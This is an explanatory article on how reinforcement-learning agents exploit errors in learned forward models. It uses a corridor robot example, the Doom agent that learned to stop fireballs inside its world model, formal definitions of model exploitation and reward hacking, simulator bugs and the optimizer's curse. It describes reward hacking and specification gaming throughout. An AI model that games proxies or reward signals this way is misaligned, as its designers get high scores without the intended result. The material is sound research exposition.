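# How agents exploit learned forward models, and how rewards built on prediction go wrong

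## Forward models and the rewards built on them

A forward model is a learned function that predicts what an agent will observe next from its current situation and the action it is about to take. Researchers also call it a dynamics model or a world model. Forward models are used mainly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. They have two uses there. An agent can practise inside the model, where it tries actions and gets predicted consequences instead of real ones. Or it can act in the real world and receive a reward based on how well or how badly the model predicted what happened. Either way, the agent's score depends on a predictor that is sometimes wrong, and training can produce agents that score highly in ways their designers did not want.

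### Agent, policy and return

A robot stands in a corridor of three squares, numbered 1 to 3 from the left. There is a wall to the left of square 1 and a charging dock to the right of square 3. At every step the robot moves one square left or right. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 1 and ends the run; every other move earns 0. The robot with its control program is the agent, its position is the state, and its rule for choosing left or right in each square is its policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions for each state, so a policy can also have the robot go right nine times in ten and left otherwise.

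A run produces a sequence of rewards, and the return condenses that sequence into one number:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ is the reward for the second, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight to the dock earns a return of 1 from square 3, 0.9 from square 2 and 0.81 from square 1. If it starts in square 2 and first steps left, it takes four moves to reach the dock and the return drops to 0.729. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through nearly the same corridor with γ = 0 and γ = 1. At γ = 0, only the final move into the dock has any value, so a robot in square 1 has no reason to prefer either direction. At γ = 1, every route that eventually reaches the dock earns the same return, so the robot has no reason to take the shortest one.

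One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at the next step. The expected length of a run, called the effective horizon, is then 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π), where the expectation averages over chance in both the policy and the environment.

The designer can specify what the agent should do only through the reward. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated reward but badly on the intended one.

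### Training a forward model

The raw material is a set of transitions, each a record of a state, an action and the state that followed: "in square 2, moved right, arrived in square 3". A forward model f with adjustable parameters θ takes the state s and action a and outputs a predicted next state. Training adjusts θ to make the average squared error over the N recorded transitions as small as possible:

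L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖f(sᵢ, aᵢ) − s′ᵢ‖²

where s′ᵢ is the next state that the agent actually observed. If the model outputs probabilities instead of a single guess, training raises the probability it gives to the observed outcome; *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024) describes both versions as ordinary supervised learning. With camera images the state is too large to predict directly, so Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, first compressed each video frame into a short code and then trained a network to predict the next code. Their data for a car-racing game came from 10,000 runs of an agent that acted at random.

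The sum in the formula includes only recorded transitions. If the robot never entered square 3 during data collection, the loss contains no term for square 3, so training doesn't correct the model there. The model still produces a prediction for that square, in the same format as all its others.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, conclude that a learned model is most accurate where it has the most training data, which may not be where the task needs accuracy. In their simulated robot tasks, one-step error fell as the controllers steered the robots towards their targets. They also expected error to grow where data was sparse in a set of simple linear systems, but it did not. Presumably a network can extrapolate correctly in systems that simple. It may not do so in a complicated system, and a policy in training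 keeps changing which states it visits. Ha and Schmidhuber saw this problem in a shooting game, where an agent trained inside the model found movements that stopped the model's monsters from firing.

### From one step to a rollout

A one-step prediction starts from a real state. In a rollout, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and the process repeats from that predicted state. Asadi, Misra and colleagues (2019) point out in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* that the model is imperfect and, after the first step, its input is also wrong.

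A short derivation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and suppose the model stretches any difference between two inputs by at most a factor L. If the error after k steps is eₖ, then eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε, and after H steps

e_H ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

Suppose ε is one centimetre and H is 20. With L = 0.5, the total stays under 2 centimetres because old errors shrink at each step. With L = 1, it can reach 20 centimetres, and with L = 1.2, about 187 centimetres. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same growth law and concludes that long rollouts can amplify small errors very quickly unless the dynamics shrink differences.

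This is a worst-case bound, and measured errors behave less uniformly. Lambert and colleagues built linear systems with three state variables and a parameter, ρ, that set how stable each system was. They trained models on 100 trajectories and tested them on another 100. For clearly stable systems, the error soon levelled off. It worsened quickly as ρ approached 1, and beyond 1 it diverged too fast for them to usefully compute or plot. Adding random noise to the system made predictions less accurate but did not make them diverge faster. In most of their simulated applications, the predictions were already useless for control by the time the error levelled off. They also note that most planning systems of a common type look 20 to 30 steps ahead, with little checking of the model's accuracy at that range.

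Designers can change the model's training target. *A Multi-step Loss Function* trains a one-step model on a weighted sum of its errors at several horizons. Asadi and colleagues instead train a model to predict the outcome of a whole sequence of actions directly from the real starting state, so it never has to take its own predictions as input.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Now suppose there is a door between square 3 and the dock, and passers-by leave it open or shut at random. Even after a thousand visits, the robot can't predict which it will find. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric. It comes from randomness in the world, and no amount of data removes it. Suppose there is also a side passage off square 1 that the robot has never entered. The passage may be blocked or clear, and a single visit would show which. Uncertainty that more data would remove is called epistemic. An agent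 should treat the two kinds differently, but a model may give the same fifty-fifty prediction for both.

The standard remedy is an ensemble: several models, trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Where data are plentiful the models should converge on the same answer, and where data are missing much less holds them together. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) sets out the usual arithmetic, which uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is:

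entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement between them

Suppose each of four models gives a probability of one half that the door is open. Their average prediction has one bit of entropy, and so does each individual prediction, so disagreement is zero and the formula counts the uncertainty as aleatoric. For the side passage, two models predict with certainty that it is blocked and two that it is clear. The average prediction again has one bit of entropy, but each individual prediction has zero, so the whole bit is disagreement. For positions and other continuous quantities, researchers measure disagreement by the variance among the models' predictions.

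Ensemble disagreement is only an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and recent papers have criticized it. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that when the models are too simple for the problem, such as straight lines fitted to a strongly curved relationship, the error from the poor fit is counted as randomness in the world. The members may then agree closely and all be wrong. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that where the training data leave the answer open, the members disagree because of their random starting weights, and a training setting controls how much. In one case that it works out exactly, doubling that setting quadruples the apparent uncertainty although the data have not changed. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) observes that if a designer deploys the averaged ensemble as a single predictor, the same disagreement becomes part of that predictor's own entropy,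 which is conventionally labeled aleatoric rather than epistemic.

Ensembles are still useful because high disagreement among their members is a reasonable sign that a model is extrapolating, though low disagreement is much weaker evidence that the model is right.

### Imagined outcomes and rewards for prediction

Both uses of forward models date from around 1990. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described Dyna, which applies one learning rule alternately to real moves and to hypothetical moves from a learned model. With 100 hypothetical moves for each real one, Dyna generally found the best path through a small maze by its fourth trip. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, recalled his 1990 idea of rewarding a controller whenever its world model predicted wrongly, and proposed rewarding improvement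 in the model instead.

In Dyna and its descendants, the policy acts in rollouts generated by the model, and training raises its imagined return, Ĵ(π), the return it earns when the model's predictions stand in for the real environment. Real trials are slow and expensive and can break the robot, while imagined ones need only computing time. The approach is no longer confined to robots and games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports successful use of world models in agents built on language models. The designer wants a high J(π), the return in the real environment, but Ĵ(π) agrees with it only as far as the model is right about the states that the policy reaches.

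In Schmidhuber's line of work, the agent acts in the real environment and the model supplies the reward. This is one form of intrinsic reward, which is computed from the agent's own predictions or experience rather than from success at a task. A robot that moves left or right at random in a long corridor needs about a million moves on average to reach a dock a thousand squares away, and it receives no reward until then. An intrinsic reward gives it something to learn from in the meantime. Not all intrinsic rewards need a forward model. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) separates rewards for prediction error from rewards for novelty, such as a bonus for states the agent has seldom visited. One version of Dyna added a bonus that grew with the time since the agent had last tried an action.

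A designer can reward the agent with the model's squared error e on the latest transition, with the drop in e after the model has trained on the new data, or with −e, which is highest when the prediction was exactly right. The table compares these rewards with imagined return.

| The agent's reward | What the designer wants | What the reward measures | Where the two come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
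| Imagined return | A policy that does well in the real environment | Return in rollouts that the forward model generates | States where the model errs in the policy's favour |
| Prediction error | Visits to places the model has yet to learn | Any mismatch between prediction and observation | Randomness that no model can predict |
| Improvement in prediction | Experience that teaches the model something useful | The fall in the model's error after training | Patterns that are easy to learn and of no use |
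| Accuracy of prediction | An agent that understands and controls its surroundings | Low error in situations that the agent itself selects | Places where nothing happens |

When the reward is prediction error, the controller and the model compete. In the 1990 system, as *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) describes it, the controller learns to increase the error that the model learns to reduce, so one's loss is the other's gain. This works well in a fully predictable corridor, where the robot moves on once the model has learned a square because that square no longer yields reward. The random door keeps yielding reward, so the robot gets stuck there, as agents do in front of a television showing noise. Rewarding accuracy instead favors whatever is already predictable. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), an essay by Schmidhuber,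 describes a hypothetical agent that always stays in the dark, with a history that is perfectly regular and quite uninteresting. Rewarding improvement in prediction avoids both problems, at least in principle, because neither darkness nor pure noise leaves the model anything further to learn, but the reward does not depend on whether what the model learns is worth knowing.

Failures of imagined return are detected differently from failures of the other three rewards. Imagined return includes rewards for events that may never occur, so running the policy in the real environment can expose the gap, as when the model predicted a return of 0.9 and the robot earned nothing. Rewards for error, improvement or accuracy come from experiences the agent has actually had. A robot that spends the afternoon watching the door open and shut has earned its full reward under the rule it was given, so the designer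 needs a separate measure of whether the exploration served its purpose to call that behavior a failure.

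## What model exploitation is, and what it is not

Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a forward model of a shooting game, and the gap between its imagined and real return was very large. The game is a level of VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom, in which monsters at one end of a room shoot fireballs at the player at the other end. The player can move left, move right or stay put, and earns one point for each time step survived. A run stops after 2,100 steps, and the task counts as solved if an agent averages more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive runs. Those step counts are about 60 and 20 seconds of play, according to their longer write-up, *World Models* (2018).

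### An agent trained inside a model of Doom

The system has three components. A vision network, V, compresses each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into a code of 64 numbers. A memory network, M, is the forward model. It takes the current code, the action and its memory of the game so far, and predicts the next code and whether the player is about to die. A controller, C, picks the action from a weighted sum of its inputs. Ha and Schmidhuber deliberately kept C small, with 1,088 adjustable weights compared with about 1.7 million in M.

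As with the car-racing game, they recorded random play and trained V first and M second. They then trained C without the real game. C chose each action, M supplied each new code, and the run ended when M's predicted probability of death rose above one half. An evolutionary search ran 64 versions of C, 16 times each, and produced the next generation from those that survived longest on average.

In early experiments, the agent survived some runs by moving so that the monsters never fired. When a fireball began to form, the agent extinguished it by moving a certain way. No movement has these effects in the real game. M had learned only which images tend to follow which, and it could not even track the number of monsters in the room.

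At each step, M outputs a mixture of five bell curves, each with its own probability, and its prediction is a random draw from that mixture. A mixture suits events that either happen or don't, such as a monster firing. A temperature setting, τ, controls how random the draw is. The usual rule raises each curve's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If M gives a probability of 0.9 to "the monster waits" and 0.1 to "the monster fires", the chance of a shot is 0.1 at τ = 1 and about 0.13 at τ = 1.15. It falls to about 0.012 at τ = 0.5 and to about one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1.

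Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the spread across runs.

| Temperature | In the model | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
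| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did. Nearly every policy would have scored close to the maximum, so training had almost no basis for preferring one to another, and the agent did about as well in the real game as random play. The agent that extinguished fireballs is a clearer case of exploitation, even though the 0.10 agent has the largest gap in the table, because its score depended on particular movements that training had selected.

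Raising the temperature helped in two ways. It brought the fireballs back, on less predictable paths, so the agent had something to dodge. It also made tricks unreliable, because a sequence of movements that works only when M is in one precise state will often fail if random draws can push M into other states. Dodging works in most of those states. At 1.15 the model was harder than the real game, and the agent survived longer in the game. At 1.30 the model was so hard that the agent learned less, although its results in the game varied far less from run to run, and Ha and Schmidhuber describe its strategy as less risky. A designer could not have used scores in the model to choose the temperature, because they were highest at 0.10, which gave the worst results in the real game.

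C also had the unusual advantage of receiving M's running memory as an input. That memory consists of 1,024 numbers, and all but 64 of C's weights applied to it. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine as well as the screen. Each action changes M's memory, which determines what M predicts next, so C can learn which actions put the memory into states that produce no fireballs. In the real game, M still runs alongside and C still receives its memory, but the game's own code determines when the monsters fire.

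The same access raised the average score in their car-racing task from 632 to 906. They report no Doom results for a controller without it, so its contribution to the cheating is plausible but unmeasured.

### A definition based on order

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, note that researchers settled on the phrase "model exploitation" only after this experiment and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues, although "exploit" had appeared in this sense in the 1990s. They propose an exact definition. A transition model T gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The real environment has one, and a forward model is an attempt to copy it. Keep the reward, the starting states and the discount factor fixed. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′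 such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In other words, π earns more than π′ under one model and less under the other.

For example, the robot in the corridor starts in square 1, with γ = 0.9, and can either walk right to the dock or take the side passage. The forward model has no data on the passage and predicts that it leads to the dock in two moves. The passage is actually blocked, and the robot pushes against the obstruction forever.

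| Policy | Real return | Imagined return |
|---|---|---|
| Walk right | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Take the passage | 0 | 0.9 |

The order reverses, so the forward model and the real corridor are exploitable. Training inside the model will favor the passage, and the robot will never reach the dock.

The definition depends only on how the policies are ordered, so a tiny reversal counts as much as a disastrous one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore add a version with a tolerance ε, which requires the difference in return between the two policies to be larger than ε both in the model and in reality. In the corridor, the real difference is 0.81 but the imagined difference is only 0.09. With a tolerance of 0.1, this pair would not count as exploitation, even though the robot loses its whole return. A model that passes this test has no strong disagreements with reality about which policy is better, but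 a slight preference in the model can still lead to a large loss in reality.

The definition is also symmetric, which makes it broader than the everyday meaning of exploitation. Suppose the passage is a shortcut but the model predicts that it is blocked. Walking right returns 0.81 both in reality and in the model, while the passage returns 0.9 in reality and 0 in the model. The order is reversed again, so the definition applies. But a robot trained in this model walks right and gets the 0.81 that the model predicted, so it misses the better route and gains nothing from the model's error.

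A forward model is exploitable if a reversal exists among the available policies. A policy exploits the model if training has moved it towards higher imagined return by using the model's errors, and the gain is absent in the real environment. Exploitability is the weaker condition, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that it is nearly unavoidable when the set of policies is rich enough.

### Models that are wrong and policies that are lucky

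A model can be wrong and still rank policies correctly. Suppose the forward model gives the passage a probability p of being clear, when it is actually always blocked. The imagined return from taking the passage is 0.9p, which exceeds the 0.81 from walking right only if p is above 0.9. At p = 0.5, the model is badly wrong about the passage, but the robot still walks right.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, where the agent earns 1 for every step it spends in the first state. Their wrong model mixes the true transition probabilities with pure chance, 70 to 30. Calculated from the published probabilities, the return from always taking the first action is 5.70 in the true environment and 4.85 in the model. The return from always taking the second is 1.23 in the true environment and 1.86 in the model. The model gets both returns wrong but ranks the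 two policies correctly. It also correctly ranks all policies that pick the first action with the same probability in every state, so an agent restricted to these policies could train in the wrong model and still choose the best one. But an agent that can vary its choice by state has many more chances to find two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a model trivial if it gives every policy the same return. Such a model counts as unexploitable because it never ranks one policy above another, so it can't reverse the order of any two. The Doom model at a temperature of 0.10 was close to trivial. Being unexploitable therefore doesn't make a model good, and a designer also needs to know that the model can distinguish good policies from bad ones.

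Luck in the real environment can also hide the model's error. Suppose the passage is clear on one day in ten. The real expected return from taking it is 0.09, still far below 0.81, so the order is still reversed. But a test on a clear day would return 0.9, as the model predicted, and the designer would see nothing wrong. The definition handles this case correctly because it compares expected returns, but a designer needs enough runs to estimate them.

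A policy can also be lucky every time. Suppose the passage contains a conveyor belt that is missing from the model and always carries the robot to the dock in two moves. The model predicts the correct return even though it is wrong about how the robot gets there. Taking the passage is then the better policy in reality too, so neither the formal nor the everyday definition counts it as exploitation. A designer might still be wary of a policy that works for reasons the model did not capture, since it could fail in another building.

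### Reward hacking

Several other failures also leave an agent with a misleadingly good score or a disappointing result, and they call for different repairs.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Result in the real environment |
|---|---|---|
| Model exploitation | Training selects behavior that profits from the forward model's errors | Return is lower than imagined |
| Reward hacking | The stated reward differs from what the designer wants | Stated reward can be high while the intended one is low |
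| Simulator bug | Hand-written code departs from the physics it represents | High scores in the simulator may vanish on a physical machine |
| Plain inaccuracy | The forward model's errors distort returns without training selecting for them | Return differs from the prediction |
| Objective mismatch | Designers train the model for accuracy but use it for control | An accurate-looking model can support poor control |
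| Goal misgeneralization | The agent learns a goal that fits only the training situations | Good results in training, bad ones in new situations |

Bhamidipaty and colleagues modeled their definition on an earlier one for reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if some policy earns a higher return than another under the first function but a lower return under the second. In this earlier definition, the environment stays fixed and the reward varies.

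Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no reversal is possible. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning it earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. Ignoring differences in the rooms' values can also cause a reversal. Rewarding all rooms equally is safe when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the reward favors cleaning the attic and bedroom over cleaning the kitchen alone, although those two rooms together are worth only 2.5 to the owner.

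In a real environment, the robot at the blocked passage would collect no reward, so a test there would reveal the problem. The robot that cleans only the attic would still collect its full stated reward, because the error is in what the owner asked for.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that every exploitation can be rewritten as a reward hack. They use discounted visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The new reward for each action is its visit count under the bad policy minus its count under the good one, both measured in the real environment. In the corridor, the robot that pushes at the blocked passage has a count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for pushing. The robot that walks right has counts of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for its three moves. The new reward is 10 for each push at the passage and −1, −0.9 and −0.81 for moving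 right from squares 1, 2 and 3. Under this reward, pushing earns 100 and walking right earns about −2.47. Under the original reward, pushing earns 0 and walking right earns 0.81. The two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable.

This equivalence is mathematical and does not identify the cause of the failure. No designer wrote a reward for pushing at a blocked passage. More data on the passage would help the robot, but correcting the real reward would not.

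The reverse conversion fails. Suppose an agent has two buttons and earns 1 for each press of the left one, but its designer wanted it to press the right one. With γ = 0.9, always pressing left earns 10 under the stated reward and 0 under the intended one, while always pressing right earns 0 and 10, respectively. The rewards are therefore hackable. But both depend only on which button the agent presses, so predictions about what happens next don't affect the return, and no forward model of this situation could be exploitable.

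Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, arguably too strict. It counts reversals that training would probably never reach, which is also why the exploitation definition is broad. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to end up solving climate change, though a policy that did so would score badly on dishes and very well on what people want. They also stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked.

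*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more practical standard. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the stated reward correlates with the true one. Hacking occurs when optimizing the stated reward produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. The same test could be applied to forward models, with the policy that collected the data as the base. In Doom that was random play, which survived 210 steps, so the agents trained at temperatures of 0.10 and 0.50 would fail the test and the other three would pass. The test would miss an agent that gained part of its score by exploiting the model but still beat random play.

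### Bugs in hand-written simulators

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It counts the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so the term covers both model exploitation and the exploitation of simulator bugs. One of its examples is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) similarly retells the Doom case among stories of agents that broke the intended constraints of their training environments.

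These groupings make sense for a study of surprising behavior, but they can hide which component failed. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents to make a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run as fast as possible. The agents planned with an ensemble of learned forward models, and the researchers tuned the training settings by automatic search. Some agents learned to cartwheel instead of run. The top five in one search averaged a return of about 50,000. Tuning improved final returns roughly tenfold over settings chosen by human experts. Some cheetahs went so fast that the simulation failed with a numerical overflow.

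*The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that planned with learned models and broke the simulation of a cheetah it was controlling. The agent had learned to turn stumbles into cartwheels and chain them together. The paper reproduces the simulator's warning that the simulation had become unstable, and attributes the breakdown to a bug that let the cheetah's forward speed grow without limit. This was not model exploitation, because what broke was MuJoCo, a physics simulator written by programmers, which served as the real environment in this experiment. The high returns were measured in that environment, and the learned models had to predict cartwheels well enough for the planner to keep producing them.

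The case looks different if the goal is to control a physical robot. MuJoCo is then a model of the physical world, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues' definition applies to any two transition models, whether learned or written by hand. If the cartwheeling policy beat an ordinary run in MuJoCo but lost to it on a physical machine, the simulator would be exploitable. Roboticists call such differences between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* points out that for agents working in digital settings, the simulation can be the reality, so an exploit found in training may keep working.

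Planners have also exploited a learned model of the same half-cheetah. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) compares the reward a learned model predicted for a planned sequence of actions with the reward the sequence earned in the simulator. A planner that adjusted its actions by following the slope of the predicted reward easily exploited the model's inaccuracies. A planner that only sampled and compared sequences exploited them less. In cart-pole, a simpler task with fewer controls, the planners did not exploit the model.

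### Inaccuracy, objective mismatch and goal misgeneralization

Some model errors make the real return lower than predicted without any policy exploiting them. Suppose the corridor has no side passage, and the robot's wheels slip on one move in ten, leaving it where it was. A model that ignores slipping predicts a return of 0.81 from square 1, while the real return is about 0.78. The robot has still chosen the best policy. Training did not steer the policy toward the error, and further training would not enlarge it. If we called every gap between imagined and real return "exploitation", we would group this harmless case with the blocked passage.

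In objective mismatch, designers train a forward model to make accurate one-step predictions, then use it to earn reward, which played no part in the training. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, where they compared 1,000 models of the cart-pole task and 2,400 of the half-cheetah. On data that covered the whole range of possible states, models that predicted better showed no clear tendency to earn more reward.

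They also attacked a cart-pole model by adjusting only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered reward without making its predictions on test data less accurate. Reward fell from 176 to 98, while the accuracy score improved slightly. The researchers were searching for a model that made the planner perform badly, whereas in model exploitation the model stays fixed and training or planning searches for behavior that the model overrates. The two are closely connected. If the planner found the best plan according to the altered model's predictions, that model must have ranked some poor plans above better ones. But mismatch can also produce a model that is unhelpful without inflating any policy's score. Because of mismatch, a low average error is weak evidence of safety.

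Goal misgeneralization can happen without a forward model. Suppose the robot trains in real corridors where the dock is always on the right. It learns to go right, earns full reward, and then goes right in a new corridor where the dock is on the left. The reward was correct, but going right always led to the dock during training, so the reward didn't favor one goal over the other.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that one can also see this as the agent exploiting a training-time model of the situations it will meet later. The comparison is useful in one respect, since in both cases a policy looks good in one setting and fails in another, but it stretches the term. The only "model" here is the designer's assumption that new corridors will resemble the old ones, and during training the robot gained nothing by going right rather than to the dock. Training in corridors with the dock on either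 side would have helped, but more accurate predictions of the training corridors would not.

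## Why optimisation finds the model's errors

A policy can have a high imagined return because it is good or because the forward model overestimates its return. Training inside the model raises imagined return either way. An error that would rarely affect a randomly chosen policy can therefore determine the policy that training produces.

### Picking the best-looking plan

Suppose a planner compares ten plans, each with a true value of 0. The model's estimate of each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any plan picked in advance, the estimate is correct on average. But the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and the highest of ten estimates averages 1.54.

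| Plans compared | Expected estimate of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and calculated its size for up to ten options. When the number of plans N is large, the overestimate is close to σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Going from a thousand plans to a million increases the overestimate by only about half, while doubling σ doubles it.

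The plans don't have to be equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Write v for a plan's true value and v̂ for its estimate, and let c be the chosen plan and b the truly best one. Then

v̂(c) − v(c) ≥ v̂(c) − v(b) ≥ v̂(b) − v(b).

The first inequality holds because no plan is truly better than b, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the chosen plan's overestimate averages zero or more.

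A decision-maker can overestimate an option's value and still choose the best one. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse" (2007) replaces their original figures for this case, which were too low. At Δ = 1, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates its value by 0.54 on average. At Δ = 2, the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time, and the average overestimate is still 0.21. A gap between imagined and real return is therefore weaker evidence of exploitation than a model ranking two policies in the wrong order.

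A forward model's errors are also fixed once training ends, unlike the random draws in this example. The averages are therefore taken over the many models that different data or starting weights might have produced. Once a planner finds a plan that its model overrates, it can find that plan again every time.

Errors that all plans share do little harm. If the model overrates every plan by 5, the order of the plans stays the same. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tested this with planners that choose actions by comparing a predicted outcome with an image of the goal. To compare models on the same plans, they fixed 128 candidates for each situation and ran them all in a simulator. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but it clearly improved the choice of plan in only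 seven. In one case, on a cube-moving task, prediction error fell by 23% but the chosen plans were no better. Improvement in the chosen plans correlated more strongly with reductions in the part of the error that can reorder plans (rank correlation 0.82) than with reductions in prediction error as a whole (0.61).

More search can help or hurt, depending on how large these plan-specific errors are. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why such planners fail. In a search failure, the model would have scored a known working plan above the chosen one, but the planner never tried it. In a scoring failure, the model gives a better score to a plan that doesn't work. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, 17 of one planner's 20 failures were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the model never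 scored the known solution above the chosen plan in the failed cases.

The scoring rule was sound on Metaworld. When Jia and colleagues applied it to images of real outcomes, it separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the model's predicted outcomes, it scored 0.54. Making the search four times larger brought real outcomes closer to the goal only in the settings where search was the problem. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging the actions from similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127. Letting the model choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87. The most direct evidence that model error was responsible comes from PushT. When the researchers changed only the precision of the models' stored weights, lowering it, the failures became mostly scoring failures.

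More search can help even when a model often picks the wrong plan. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that a small search in a maze task left a successful plan among the final candidates in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-scored plan succeeded in 56.2%. On Push-T, however, a larger search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%, because the final candidates included a working plan far more often.

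The type of search may matter less than the half-cheetah result in the previous section suggests. There, planners that followed the slope of the predicted reward exploited the model more than planners that sampled plans did. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no such difference in another simulated task. With plans of ten steps, every planner overestimated its return by 2.05 to 2.19. The paper attributes this optimism to how it trained its estimate of later rewards, which deliberately favoured better outcomes. Because the overestimate was nearly the same for every planner, it probably did not depend on how well a particular planner found errors.

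### Leaving the data behind

A forward model's errors are usually larger where it has less data, so a planner that picks the plan with the highest estimated value tends to favour unfamiliar plans. Suppose 990 plans stay close to the model's data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while 10 plans go where it has little data and have errors with a standard deviation of 1. All 1,000 plans have a true value of 0. On average, the highest estimate is about 0.32 among the familiar plans and 1.54 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner picks an unfamiliar plan about 99% of the time, although only 1% of the plans are unfamiliar.

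Training a policy has the same effect gradually. Each update changes which actions the policy takes and which states it reaches, so the model must make predictions for situations that differ from its training data. Researchers call this distribution shift, and Levine and colleagues point out that it affects states and actions separately. The robot in the corridor might try a new action in a familiar square, such as turning into the side passage, and end up somewhere it has never been. The policy moves toward unfamiliar states where the model predicts too much reward and away from those where it predicts too little, so the errors it continues to encounter are mostly overestimates.

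In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on data from one policy, then measured the model's error as they continued to improve the policy without retraining the model. The error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. It rose more slowly when the model had been trained on more data, so additional data helped even in situations it did not cover.

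They also derived a lower bound on the real return J(π) in terms of the imagined return Ĵ(π):

J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − [2γr(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4rε_π/(1 − γ)]

Here r is the largest possible reward per step, ε_m is the model's error on the states that the old policy visited, and ε_π is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. Both ε_m and ε_π are measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and r = 1, so that the return can't exceed 10, and ε_m = 0.01. If the policy hasn't changed, real return can fall short of imagined return by at most 1.8. If the policy has changed by 0.01, this limit rises to 5.8. At a change of 0.05 it is 21.8, which is more than the largest possible return, so the bound is no longer informative.

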